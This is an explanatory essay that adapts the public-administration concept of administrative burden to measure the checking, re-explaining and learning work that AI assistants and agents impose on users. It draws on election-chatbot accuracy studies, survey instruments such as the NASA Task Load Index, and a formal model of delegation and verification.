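# Measuring the costs AI assistants and agents offload onto the people they serve

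## What users pay for an assistant's help

AI assistants and agents save people work, but they also create some. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers requests in conversation. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools or acting in other software. Users of either have to find out what it can do, give it the background it lacks, explain again when it misunderstands, check the result and fix any mistakes. Since the early 2010s, scholars of public administration have studied the similar work citizens do to get government services, such as filling in forms, waiting in queues and providing documents. They call this work administrative burden, and much of their analysis also applies to AI users.

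In late 2026, assistants search the web, cite sources, draft documents and answer questions on almost anything. About half of US adults use them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Agents write and test software, fill in forms and navigate websites, then hand the result to a person who usually did not watch them work.

### A voter's question

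*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots in June 2026 on questions about how and when to vote. The researchers, working for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation, wrote 15 ordinary questions for each of ten US states with advice from election officials. They compared each reply with an answer key they built from official sources. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were right on the main point but left out something the voter needed, such as a deadline, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong.

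At a 12% error rate, a voter who checks every answer checks about eight for each error she finds. A voter who checks nothing saves that time but risks acting on the errors, some of which could make her miss a deadline. For 2026, Arizona gives voters five calendar days after an election to fix a ballot signature that officials could not match. Five of the six chatbots gave the older limit of five business days in at least one language. In November 2026 the older limit would end two days later, so a voter who trusted the answer could bring the right papers after the deadline had passed.

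Bad answers mostly don't look bad. De la Fuente and colleagues found that chatbots often gave definite answers where the rule was conditional or had recently changed, with no warning to the user. The number and type of sources behind an answer had no clear relation to its accuracy either. But a lack of any citations was a useful warning sign, since only a third of the answers without them were complete.

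The 12% error rate can't be generalized to all chatbot answers, or even to all those about elections, because the researchers picked states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, asked each question once, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces instead of the apps that voters use. States United asked more basic questions in three states in early 2026 and found no factual errors, down from 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT the previous autumn. But ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers, so a voter could get a correct answer and still have to work out where to confirm it.

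### Where the framework came from

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, two American scholars of public policy, did most of the work of developing the concept of administrative burden. Earlier work, some of it Moynihan's own, had defined it as a person's experience of policy implementation as onerous. In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) divided that experience into learning, compliance and psychological costs. They also shifted attention from the rule to the person who has to deal with it. A rule that looks minor to the official who designed it may make someone give up, and the official may never hear about it.

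They distinguished burden from red tape. In the research literature, red tape is bad by definition, so a rule that serves a legitimate purpose doesn't count as red tape, however tedious it is. Burdens, however, can be worthwhile. This distinction applies well to AI, where checking an answer about a ballot deadline is a burden but sensible.

Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to get it. The standard example is the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US tax credit for people in low-paid work. *Administrative Burdens and Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes, Michener and colleagues, 2023) reports that about a fifth of those eligible never receive it, partly because some have never heard of it. In a study of childless tax filers who qualified but had not applied, a notice explaining the benefit raised take-up by 31 percentage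 points.

With AI, the learning cost is the effort of finding out what a system can do and how to get it to do it. One example from the voting tests involves Utah, which asks for four identification digits on a mail ballot but still counts a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature fallback. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the fallback. The chatbots could usually provide the information, but voters had to know enough to ask for it.

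Compliance costs are the burdens of meeting an institution's demands, such as filling in forms, gathering documents, paying fees and waiting on hold. Tennessee made families renew their children's Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, by mailing back a 49-page form. Almost 250,000 children lost coverage, most of them because the form was late, incomplete or never returned. AI systems don't require such forms, but users still have to supply context, re-explain (repeat, rephrase or add to a request after the AI has misunderstood or lost track of the conversation), verify the output and correct it. Verification here means anything a person does to find out whether the output is correct before relying on it. For an answer about voting, that could be opening the state election website or asking a neighbour who worked at the polls.

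Psychological costs are the stress, frustration, stigma or loss of control that people experience when dealing with a service. Some people who use food stamps, the US grocery benefit, have felt shamed at the checkout. In a survey that Moynihan and colleagues cite, 27% of people who probably qualified for the benefit but did not receive it said they would not apply, many because they did not want to depend on a handout or be seen using it. The voter with a chatbot is more likely to feel irritated at having to rephrase a question for the third time, and to keep doubting whether the deadline is right.

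### Three claims about burdens

*Administrative Burden* (Herd and Moynihan, 2018), a book that followed the article, argued that burdens matter, that they result from design choices, and that they fall hardest on the people least able to deal with them.

Arkansas once required Medicaid recipients to report their work through an online system that many found hard to use and many others did not know about. More than 18,000 people lost coverage. By one estimate that Herd, Hoynes and colleagues cite, 95% of them still qualified, because they were working or should have been exempt. That estimate suggests that a policy written to exclude people who were not working mostly excluded people who didn't manage the reporting.

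Herd and Moynihan illustrate the second claim with the American tax return. Employers and banks have already sent the tax authority most of the information an ordinary taxpayer fills in. For an estimated 40% of taxpayers, the authority could calculate the bill and ask them to confirm it, which would save about 225 million hours a year. California ran a small version of this scheme, and its users liked it. Intuit, which sells tax-preparation software, spent heavily on lobbying against a national version. The work exists either way, and someone decides whether the citizen or the state does it, though not necessarily out of malice. Herd and Moynihan attribute some burdens to politics and others to agencies that lack the staff or computers to take on the work.

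AI companies make the same kind of decision, and can do so overnight. On or around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the tests by States United, Google AI began to answer many election questions with a bare list of links. The average answer went from about 225 words and 3.7 links to nine words and 9.6 links. The earlier summaries had mentioned an official state election site 55.6% of the time, but the lists never recommended one. Google could no longer get a deadline wrong in its own words, but voters now had to open the links, decide which to trust and assemble the answer themselves. OpenAI has gone in the other direction. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership with Democracy Works, a civic nonprofit, to display reliable voting and registration information when people ask ChatGPT about those topics. That could spare voters some checking, provided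 they trust the source.

A politician who wants fewer people on Medicaid may welcome a long application form, whereas an AI company presumably wants people to keep using its product. But until users leave, the company loses no money from the time they spend checking answers and rephrasing requests, so it has only a weak reason to measure that time.

### User capacity

The third claim needs a term, user capacity, for the time, knowledge, language, health, money and equipment that a person can draw on to use and check an AI system. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues give a similar list for citizens dealing with the state, adding social networks, flexible working hours and a reliable phone or internet connection. *Human Capital and Administrative Burden* (Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues, 2019) focuses on executive functioning, the mental abilities people use to plan, concentrate on a task and finish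 it. Illness, ageing and lack of money can weaken those abilities, and they are also common reasons for needing help. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues call this a Catch-22, because the people who most need help are the least able to overcome the barriers to getting it.

Some economists, however, have argued that a hassle can be useful as an "ordeal mechanism", because people who badly need a benefit will put up with a queue and people who need it less will not, so scarce money goes to those who need it most. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues think the evidence leans against this, since complicated hassles screen for education and spare time as much as for need, but they grant that the question is empirical and the answer may vary between programmes.

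The same dispute will come up with AI. When someone relies on a chatbot's answer without checking it, the answer may have mattered so little that checking would have wasted their time. Or it may have mattered a great deal, but they had no time to check, could not read the official page, or did not know there was one. An outside observer cannot tell which is the case. The Spanish-speaking voter is a reasonable test case. She gets more wrong answers, and if her county publishes its rules only in English, each answer is also harder for her to check. Measuring how much capacity changes the burden of using AI will take evidence, and the result may differ from what researchers have found for welfare forms.

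### Gross burden, net burden and residual error

In *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*, Matt Webb, who works on AI agents for the British government, treats the three costs as jobs for AI to take over. He hopes agents might one day handle the learning, the compliance and even some of the stress on people's behalf. They might, but someone has to instruct the agent and check what it did, so people benefit only if the agent removes more burden than this work adds.

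Gross burden is all the effort a person spends on using the AI for a task, without subtracting any effort the AI saved. Net burden is the person's total effort on the task with AI minus the effort the task would have taken without it. A negative net burden means the AI saved effort. The table uses invented minutes to show how much the two can differ.

| Task | Without AI | Asking and reading | Re-explaining | Checking and correcting | Gross burden | Net burden |
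|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting by mail after a move to another county, checked | 40 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 20 | −20 |
| The same question, unchecked | 40 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 | −31 |
| The date of the election, checked | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | +2 |

The first voter spends 20 minutes on the chatbot, more than anyone else in the table, and still saves 20, because the rules for her situation would have taken 40 minutes to piece together alone. The third spends only five minutes and loses two of them, since the official website would have given the date in three. A complaint that an AI system takes a lot of checking therefore doesn't show that it wastes time. A claim that it answered in seconds doesn't show that it saved any. (Minutes are also a stand-in for effort here. They miss most of the psychological cost, and they leave out whatever time the voter once spent learning to use chatbots at all.)

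The second voter spends the least time, but she leaves the errors uncorrected. Residual error means the mistakes that remain in the result after any checking the user does. At the English error rate of 12%, a voter who needs three answers and checks none of them has about a 32% chance that at least one is outdated or wrong, if the errors are independent. At the Spanish rate, the chance is about 45%. Checking lowers these figures, but not necessarily to zero. If her checks catch three in four errors, 3% of the English answers are still wrong when she acts on them. People also make mistakes without AI, such as misreading an official page or using one that nobody has updated since the last election. A fair comparison is therefore between residual error with AI and residual error without it, just as net burden compares effort with and without AI.

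Net burden and residual error have to appear together, because a user can nearly always improve one by making the other worse. Herd and Moynihan ask a similar question about rules against fraud, which is whether it would be acceptable to stop one case of fraud for each eligible person who drops out, or for every ten, or every hundred. If the voter's checks take 11 minutes each and one answer in eight is wrong, she spends about an hour and a half checking for each error she meets. That may be reasonable for a ballot but excessive for a pub quiz. The checking time per error also rises as the tool gets better. With one wrong answer in a hundred, she would spend more than 18 hours per error and have very little reason to expect the next check to be worth it.

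## Turning administrative burden into a measure of AI use

The minutes in the voter's table were invented. To replace them with real ones, a researcher has to decide which activities count, what unit to measure them in, and who or what records them. Public administration has instruments for measuring the burden of forms and queues, and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, has others for software. Most of them predate AI assistants, and each measures only part of the work.

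| Cost | What the user does | Unit | What can record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Finds out what the system can do, tries ways of asking, attends training | Hours, mostly in the first weeks | Burden hours, entered as a one-off cost; the User Burden Scale |
| Compliance: context | Finds and pastes in background | Minutes per task | Sludge audit |
| Compliance: re-explaining | Repeats, rephrases or adds to a request | Repeated requests per task | Conversation logs; sludge audit |
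| Compliance: verification | Opens sources, redoes a sum, asks a colleague | Minutes per task; share of outputs checked | Observation; time diary |
| Compliance: correcting | Edits the output or starts again | Minutes per task | Document history; sludge audit |
| Psychological | Gets frustrated, doubts the result, feels less in control | Rating on a scale | Burden surveys; NASA Task Load Index; interviews |

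Verification is the hardest row to fill because a conversation log covers only the chat. If a user calls a colleague to confirm an answer, the call isn't recorded in the log.

The rows also overlap, since someone who rephrases a request may be repairing a misunderstanding and learning how to ask at the same time. A workable rule is to count those minutes once, as learning if the user will need fewer of them next time. *Sludge and transaction costs* (Shahab and Lades, 2021) points out that people find a process easier once they have learned it, but that the skill may be of little use in a different system. AI companies change their products often, so users may have to relearn some of what they know with each new version.

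### Burden hours

US federal agencies have to estimate how much time the public spends on their forms. They multiply the number of respondents, including businesses and state governments, by the number of responses each makes in a year and the average time per response (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The White House budget office, OMB (2023), put the total for fiscal year 2018 at 11.4 billion hours, or about 35 hours per US resident, though businesses fill in some of the forms.

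Besides the time spent filling in a form, *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, the government's instructions to agencies, counts reading the form's instructions, gathering documents, installing software, training staff and reviewing the finished form. Most of these have a close equivalent in AI use.

The total is a sum of estimates of uneven quality. In *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the four agencies it reviewed generally based their estimates on existing data, such as historical figures, although the tax authority surveyed taxpayers for its two largest collections. OMB's position, which the guide quotes, is that burden is often hard to measure precisely in absolute terms but that agencies can measure changes in it consistently. The same is probably true of AI. An employer can use a rough method to find out whether a new version of an assistant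 needs less checking, provided it uses the same method for both versions.

For example, a hypothetical housing association has 200 caseworkers, who each use an assistant to draft 1,500 letters to tenants a year. Each letter takes a caseworker eight minutes: two to give the assistant the facts of the case, one to rephrase the request, and five to read, check and correct the draft.

200 caseworkers × 1,500 letters × 8 minutes = 2,400,000 minutes = 40,000 hours a year

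Each caseworker also spends five hours in the first year learning to use the assistant, which brings the gross burden to 41,000 hours. Without the assistant, letters would take 12 minutes each, or 60,000 hours in all, so the net burden is −19,000 hours.

The guide tells agencies to report and explain the spread when the time per response varies widely. Suppose that three-quarters of the letters confirm repair appointments and take five minutes instead of ten, while the rest concern rent arrears and take 17 minutes instead of 18. Both averages are unchanged from before, but a caseworker who writes only about repairs saves 120 hours in the first year, while one who writes only about arrears saves 20.

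Agencies also convert the hours into money at market wages. *Measuring Administrative Friction* (Atzori, 2025) objects to audits that treat all lost hours as equally valuable. An hour at the busiest time of day may be worth more than one in the evening, and a wage-based price makes little sense for students and retired people, who lose no pay when they spend time on a form. Wages are a fair approximation for a workplace assistant but not for the voter, so it is safer to leave her burden in minutes.

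### Sludge audits

Burden hours don't identify which step to fix, so governments use sludge audits to find it. Behavioural scientists use "sludge" to mean friction that, without sufficient reason, makes it harder for people to do what they want. According to the OECD's *Fixing frictions* (2024), 16 governments from 14 countries carried out sludge audits in a joint programme with the Australian state of New South Wales.

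The OECD's *Spotting the sludge* describes how auditors list every action people take to find a service, start using it and reach a result. They estimate how long each step takes, then score the experience with a rubric for that type of step, such as gathering documents or navigating a website. They also look for embarrassment, distrust and accessibility problems, and for groups that take a different route.

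An auditor could keep dividing steps into smaller ones, so Shahab and Lades suggest stopping at the "required action", meaning each step a person has to take to reach the goal as that person sees it. They also advise auditors to go through the process themselves or have a non-expert do it, because people who know a system well tend not to notice what makes it hard.

New South Wales tried the method on a programme that gives away trees. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* reports that the changes cut the customer's time by 73%, a saving worth $213 per order. In a second project, clearer communications about building licences led to 32% fewer follow-up enquiries from tradespeople unsure of the requirements. Fewer follow-up enquiries would be a good sign in an assistant too, provided that users stopped asking because they understood and not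 because they gave up.

At the housing association, the required actions might be to open the tenant's file, copy the name and balance into the assistant, say what the letter is for, read the draft, ask for another if it doesn't serve that purpose, compare the amounts with the rent account, correct any errors and send the letter. Copying the balance looks like sludge because the employer could connect the assistant to the rent account, but comparing the amounts seems justified, at least while the assistant sometimes gets them wrong.

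Atzori proposes a test for such cases, which is to remove a step if

Δ(TC + OC) − ΔE > 0

TC stands for transaction costs, here the time, money and stress of going through the step. OC stands for opportunity costs, or what people could have done instead. ΔE is the efficiency the process loses without the step. For copying the balance, ΔE is close to zero once the systems share data. For comparing the amounts, it depends on how many errors the check catches and what those errors would have cost.

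Variation between users complicates audits of AI more than audits of forms. A form asks every applicant the same questions in the same order, but two users with the same task may have very different conversations with an assistant. The OECD recommends that auditors map several routes through a service, and to do this for an assistant they would probably have to observe many people using it.

Rare routes matter because an average can hide the problems people face on them. Brazil's government website gets over 105 million account-recovery requests a year and handles 97% of them automatically. The remaining 3% is still about 3 million requests, and the barriers that persist mainly affect the most vulnerable users.

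### Asking people how it felt

Researchers ask people about doubt and irritation because timing a task can't measure them. *Everyday Administrative Burdens and Inequality* (Martin, Delaney and Doyle, 2022) surveyed 2,243 UK adults about ten kinds of personal administration, including tax, bills, debt and health. People reported how much time they had spent on each over the past day or month, and how they had felt while doing it. They spent about an hour a day in total. Bills, shopping for goods and services, and savings took the most time, but government benefits, debt and tax were the most unpleasant, so ranking the burdens by time alone would have been misleading.

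Martin and colleagues counted dealings with companies and the state together, since both involve complicated forms, long waits and stress. That is a precedent for applying the framework to AI companies. They also warn that people who find a task too burdensome may never start it and so report no time on it. A survey of people who use an assistant would likewise miss those who tried it for a week and gave up.

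Researchers have a three-question scale for administrative burden in the food stamp program. It covers how difficult it was to find information, how the paperwork went and how frustrated the person felt. Respondents answer about their own latest experience, because people are bad at predicting how a burden would affect them. The questions would need little rewording for AI use. For example, the paperwork question could instead cover explaining the task and checking the result.

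*User Burden Scale* (Suh, Shahriaree and colleagues, 2016) covers more kinds of burden, with 20 items about computing systems in six groups: difficulty of use, physical burden, time and social burden, mental and emotional burden, privacy, and money. Suh and colleagues checked that the items gave consistent results, that scores agreed with similar scales, and that scores were related to whether people had abandoned a system or still used it.

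Difficulty of use roughly corresponds to learning costs, and mental and emotional burden to psychological ones. Privacy and money have no row in the table above, but any account of AI use should include them, since a caseworker who gives an assistant the facts of a case may be disclosing a tenant's debts. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that the scale misses the effort of checking outputs and the difficulty of writing prompts. A researcher could add questions on both, but would then have to validate the scale again.

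### The NASA Task Load Index

Researchers at NASA developed the Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) in the 1980s, at first for aviation. Nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, used it, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026). It is therefore the instrument that experiments on AI are most likely to use.

People usually fill in the index right after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure (which the index calls temporal demand), effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. On the performance scale, a high number means a poor performance. In the original version, they also compare the six dimensions in all 15 possible pairs and choose which of each pair matters more to their idea of workload. Each dimension's weight is the number of times they choose it.

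Suppose a caseworker has just finished an arrears letter. On a scale from 0 to 100 she rates mental demand 70, frustration 60, effort 50, time pressure 40, performance 30 and physical demand 5, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Her score is

(5×70 + 4×60 + 3×50 + 2×40 + 1×30 + 0×5) ÷ 15 ≈ 57

Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is 42.5. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two versions. Some found the plain average more sensitive, some less and some equally sensitive, so Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". A reader comparing two AI studies should at least check that both used the same version.

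A single score can hide increases in some kinds of burden when others fall. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), 13 people took a test with an ordinary assistant and with one that adapted to their expertise. With the adaptive assistant, rated effort fell from 4.53 to 4.38 and time pressure from 4.85 to 4.69, but mental demand rose from 5.00 to 5.31 and frustration from 3.69 to 3.84. A plausible cause of the increases was the adaptive assistant's longer, slower answers. The average of all six ratings still fell slightly, from 4.11 to 4.04. The sample is too small to tell whether the adaptive assistant was really more tiring, but the results show why researchers should publish the separate ratings.

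The index does rise when someone deliberately makes an assistant more laborious to use. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) added obstacles to a chatbot, including one that temporarily locked users out. All of them raised mental demand, effort and frustration compared with ordinary ChatGPT. One participant called losing access to a reply before finishing it "a waste of time". But a designer might add some friction to make people think before accepting an answer, and the index doesn't distinguish useful effort from wasted effort, so it has to be used alongside a measure of residual error.

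Hart names other limits. Ratings depend on what the person did just before, so using an assistant may seem easy after an hour of writing letters by hand. Researchers can reduce this effect by varying the order of the tasks. There is also no agreed score above which workload is too high, so the index is much better for comparing tasks than for judging whether a single task demands too much.

The effort people report may also have little to do with how much they visibly do. Hart mentions monitoring tasks that look undemanding but are exhausting because they are so boring. Someone who supervises an agent for an hour and steps in once may have found the hour harder than one would guess from the log.

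None of these instruments works well before people have done the task. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used five of the index's items to compare the effort people predicted with the effort others reported after doing the tasks. People expected the work to be lighter with AI than alone on every item. Their average prediction for working with AI was about right, but predictions were too low on three of the five items, including mental demand. *Synthetic TLX* proposes having simulated users forecast the ratings before any human attempts the task. These forecasts might help a designer choose between drafts of a product, but they don't measure the burden on real users.

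A frustration rating also misses some of what the framework means by psychological cost. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) found the broadest range of these costs among software engineers, who had lost to AI much of the work in which they exercised professional judgement. Interviews capture losses of this kind better than a rating of one task does.

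### How the UK government's AI team uses the framework

The British government already uses the concept of administrative burden to generate ideas for AI features, but not yet as a measure. Webb describes how his team, AI Studio, works from a diagram in a 2024 literature review by Halling and Baekgaard that links types of burden to their effects on different people. The team uses each box and arrow to come up with a feature. One box is loss of autonomy, so they ask how an agent might be designed to reduce it. For learning costs, they ask how an agent could help someone who doesn't know that a service exists.

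Webb also cites an estimate that UK citizens spend 15 billion hours a year on personal administration, worth £200 billion. That is about 45 minutes a day for each of roughly 55 million adults, close to the hour that Martin and colleagues found.

This way of working suits an early stage, when a team needs more ideas than it can build, but the team can't use it to tell which ideas are good. To choose between two agents, the team would need the hours and ratings for the whole task, before and after, including the work of instructing and checking the agent.

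### Where the analogy strains

The most obvious difference is that a state can compel people. Nobody has to ask a chatbot about ballot deadlines, and a user who finds an assistant more trouble than it is worth can stop using it. If she keeps using it, it presumably saves her more trouble than it causes.

That holds for some users, but many don't choose whether to use an assistant. In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), call-centre staff had to manually check the output of an assistant their organisation had introduced. Public agencies can also put an assistant between people and their benefits. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) found that assistants for US food-benefit applicants could relieve old burdens while adding new learning, compliance and psychological costs. The User Burden Scale was validated partly by whether people abandon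 systems, which can't indicate burden when people aren't allowed to stop using them.

Users who are free to leave may still stay with a tool that wastes their time. *Micro-Costs* (Brennan-Marquez and Maher, 2025) gives several reasons why markets don't remove small demands on attention, such as surveys and verification codes. Customers can't easily see these demands before they commit. Each one is so small that a company gains little by competing on it. And a company that does reduce them has trouble convincing customers, because its advertisement is one more demand on their attention. The first two reasons apply well to checking an AI's answers. During a free trial, users can see how fast an assistant writes, but not how much trouble its mistakes will cause later.

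People can walk away from the state as well as from a chatbot. The families who never returned Tennessee's 49-page form in effect did, and they lost health insurance. Someone who gives up on a chatbot usually loses a convenience and goes back to a search engine. Ten minutes of burden may be equally tedious in both cases, but it won't necessarily do the same harm.

A second difference is that officials impose some burdens on purpose, whereas no one at an AI company decides that a chatbot should get Arizona's deadline wrong. Deliberate burdens can ration benefits, protect privacy or gather useful information, as Sunstein notes in *Sludge and Ordeals*, though he thinks most of these defences look better in principle than in practice.

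However, the framework also covers burdens that nobody intended. Shahab and Lades note that paperwork can pile up over the years without anyone planning it, and the applicant spends the same time on it either way. Companies also make deliberate choices about errors they did not intend, such as how much to test a system before release, whether it shows its sources and whether it warns users when an answer is uncertain.

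Christian Catalini and his colleagues argue, in work described by MIT Sloan, that competition pushes some companies to deploy AI before people have fully checked it, because producing output is fast and cheap while verifying it is slow. In Project Syndicate in 2024, the economist Diane Coyle complained more broadly that digital tools let technology companies shift tasks from their employees to their users, with very little evidence that consumers benefit.

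Intent matters for the remedy. A government can simply decide to abolish a pointless form, but a company can't get rid of AI errors that way, so for some time the practical question will be how easy it can make those errors to find.

The third objection, and the most serious for measurement, is that AI also removes burdens, so gross burden alone is misleading. The caseworkers' 41,000 hours, for example, are fewer than the 60,000 they would have spent without the assistant.

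Net burden includes that comparison, but someone has to choose the baseline. *The efficiency-gain illusion* compared using AI with working alone and with getting help from another participant. Outside the study, people might also turn to a search engine, a template or a knowledgeable neighbour. An assistant that saves someone an hour over writing a letter from scratch may save no time if they could have just changed the date on last year's letter.

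Sometimes the person would not have done the task at all without AI. If caseworkers start sending courtesy letters because drafting has become easy, the baseline for those letters is zero minutes, so each one adds to net burden. The letters may still be worth sending, but measuring effort can't show whether they are.

### When one person saves the time and another pays

The measures so far count only the hours of the person using the AI. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that they should also count the work that users create for others. When users pass on output they have not properly checked, the work falls on whoever receives it, such as a teacher, a client, a colleague, or a judge who looks for a case that does not exist. The article adapts the idea of technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. It defines AI debt as the accumulated obligation to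 repair output that people produced faster than they validated it. This debt has a principal, an interest rate and a debtor, but someone other than the debtor frequently does the repair.

The invented housing association can show how much this changes the accounts. Suppose one letter in 100 contains a mistake, whether caseworkers write by hand or check the assistant's drafts for five minutes. If they check for only two minutes, one in 20 does. Each mistake takes the tenant an hour and a half and a caseworker half an hour to sort out.

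| 300,000 letters in the first year | Caseworkers' hours | Tenants' hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 61,500 | 4,500 | 66,000 |
| Assistant, five minutes of checking | 42,500 | 4,500 | 47,000 |
| Assistant, two minutes of checking | 33,500 | 22,500 | 56,000 |

An employer who counts only staff time will prefer the two-minute check, which saves staff another 9,000 hours but takes 18,000 from tenants. By Atzori's test, the longer check is sludge if only the caseworkers' hours count, but justified if the tenants' hours count too. Using the assistant with the two-minute check still takes 10,000 fewer hours in total than having no assistant, so even a study that counted everyone's time could report a saving while tenants spent five times as long as before dealing with the association's mistakes.

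Unlike a lender, who agrees to a loan, the tenants never agreed to correct the landlord's letters, so pollution may be a closer comparison than debt. The idea of interest is still useful, because a wrong balance takes seconds to fix in the draft and far longer once the tenant has acted on it. The article is conceptual and doesn't establish how large the debt is in practice. People also sent careless letters long before AI, so the first row of the table includes tenants' hours.

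*AI Debt* proposes remedies borrowed from software management, including registers of outstanding debt, rules for what counts as finished work, compulsory reviews, automated tests of citations and rights for recipients. Most of these return the checking to the sender, which makes sense when the sender can do it with less effort. The caseworker, who has the rent account open, can check the letter more easily than the tenant, who has to phone and wait. Software that compares the letter with the account might spare both of them the work.

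Neither the User Burden Scale nor the NASA index would capture the tenants' 18,000 extra hours, because both are questionnaires for the person who uses the system. An evaluator would have to ask the tenants, some of whom won't know that an AI drafted the letter.

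## A model of when people check AI output

The five and two minutes that the housing association's caseworkers spent checking each draft were chosen for the example. Real users decide for themselves whether to use AI and how long to check its output. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models these decisions as a trade-off between effort and mistakes. In the model, a sensible person may check nothing, saving a lot of effort but making more mistakes than she would have made without AI.

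### Two choices and two abilities

A worker has a task that an AI system could do for her. She chooses two numbers between 0 and 1. Delegation, d, is the probability that she gives the task to the AI. Checking effort, s, is how hard she checks the output, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as hard as possible). If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself.

Workers differ in two abilities. Verification reliability, α, is how well someone finds errors with a given amount of effort. Execution efficiency, β, is how little effort they need to do the task without AI. Someone can have one without the other. For example, a fast writer may be bad at spotting plausible mistakes in other people's drafts.

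The detection probability, φ(s), is the chance that the worker notices an error if there is one. It is zero if she doesn't check, and rises with effort, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. For their numerical examples, Huang and colleagues use

φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

The probability that the task ends in success is

p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

Here p_w is the worker's success rate when she does the task herself and p_a is the AI's. The three terms are the three ways to succeed: she does the task herself and gets it right, the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong but she notices and then gets it right herself.

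The effort has a similar formula:

cost(d, s) = d[C_v(s) + C_a + φ(s)(1 − p_a)C_w] + (1 − d)C_w

C_w is the effort of doing the task by hand, C_a is the cost of having the AI do it, and C_v(s) is the effort of checking. The term with φ(s) is the expected effort of redoing the task, which the worker does only after noticing that the AI is wrong. For a delegated task, the part in square brackets is roughly the gross burden, and subtracting C_w from it gives the net burden.

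The worker values a success at b, loses ℓ from a failure and dislikes effort, so she chooses d and s to maximise

b·p − ℓ(1 − p) − cost

### Two workers with the same AI

In the model's default settings, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Using the AI costs nothing, checking with effort s costs s, and doing the task by hand costs 5(1 − β). Huang and colleagues chose these values for illustration, and the units are arbitrary.

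With β = 0.5, doing the task by hand costs 2.5. The worker's payoffs are then

by hand: 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0

delegating without checking: 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1

So she delegates, although the AI is worse at the task than she is. Whether she also checks depends on α.

Catching an error gives her a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success. Success instead of failure is worth 8 + 6 = 14, so that chance is worth 10.5, or 8 after she subtracts the 2.5 for redoing the task. The AI makes an error 35% of the time, so catching every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 per task. Checking with effort s is therefore worth

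2.8φ(s) − s

At s = 0, φ rises by 2α per unit of effort. The first bit of checking therefore gains 5.6α per unit of effort and loses 1, so it is worthwhile only if α is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18.

A weak checker with α = 0.1 is below that threshold. Even at full effort, she would find only one error in six, a benefit of 0.47 for a cost of 1. So her best choice is to check nothing, and her success rate falls from 75% to 65%.

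For a strong checker with α = 1, checking pays until the next bit of effort gains exactly what it costs:

5.6α/(1 + 2αs)² = 1, so s = (√(5.6α) − 1)/(2α) ≈ 0.68

(The formula printed in the paper gives 0.67 here, but it doesn't follow from the detection function above.) With that effort he notices about 58% of the AI's errors, so his success rate is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.58 × 0.75 ≈ 0.80

| | By hand | Weak checker with AI | Strong checker with AI |
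|---|---|---|---|
| Checking effort | – | 0 | 0.68 |
| Redoing the task | – | 0 | 0.51 |
| Total effort | 2.5 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Net burden | – | −2.5 | −1.31 |
| Residual error | 25% | 35% | 20% |

A total effort of zero for the weak checker is unrealistic, since anyone who uses an assistant has to at least ask for something. Adding 0.5 to both totals for asking and supplying context would not change the checking choices.

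A similar split appears in *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026), a model of shoppers deciding whether to trust a platform's recommendation. Shoppers who can check the recommendation easily do so, and the rest accept it without checking if that is better for them than rejecting it.

### Why checking time understates the burden

The weak checker saves effort by not checking AI output, but she hands over 35 faulty results in every 100, compared with 20 for the other worker and the 25 she would have produced by hand. If an employer asked both workers only how long they spend checking, their truthful answers would make her seem to have the lighter burden and the more useful assistant.

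Comparing only people who do check doesn't solve the problem. With the same values, a worker with α = 0.25 and one with α = 7.4 both spend about 0.37 on checking. The less reliable checker stops there because more checking would find too few errors, and is left with a residual error of 31%. The more reliable checker stops because he has already found most of the errors, and is left with 13%. A study that measures checking time therefore needs to measure residual error too.

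*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a way to combine time and errors without deciding in advance how bad an error is. It divides the time saved per task by the number of extra errors per task to get the break-even cost of an error. The weak checker saves 2.5 units per task and makes 0.1 more errors, so her way of working saves effort overall only if each extra error takes less than 25 units to put right, ten times the effort of the original task. A typo in an internal memo may take less than that to fix, but a wrong balance in an arrears letter probably does not.

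### Why behaviour jumps

The worker's payoff is linear in d. If delegating one task in ten is better for her than delegating none, delegating all ten is better still. So unless she is exactly indifferent, she delegates either everything or nothing, and a tiny change in her ability or the AI's can move her from one to the other.

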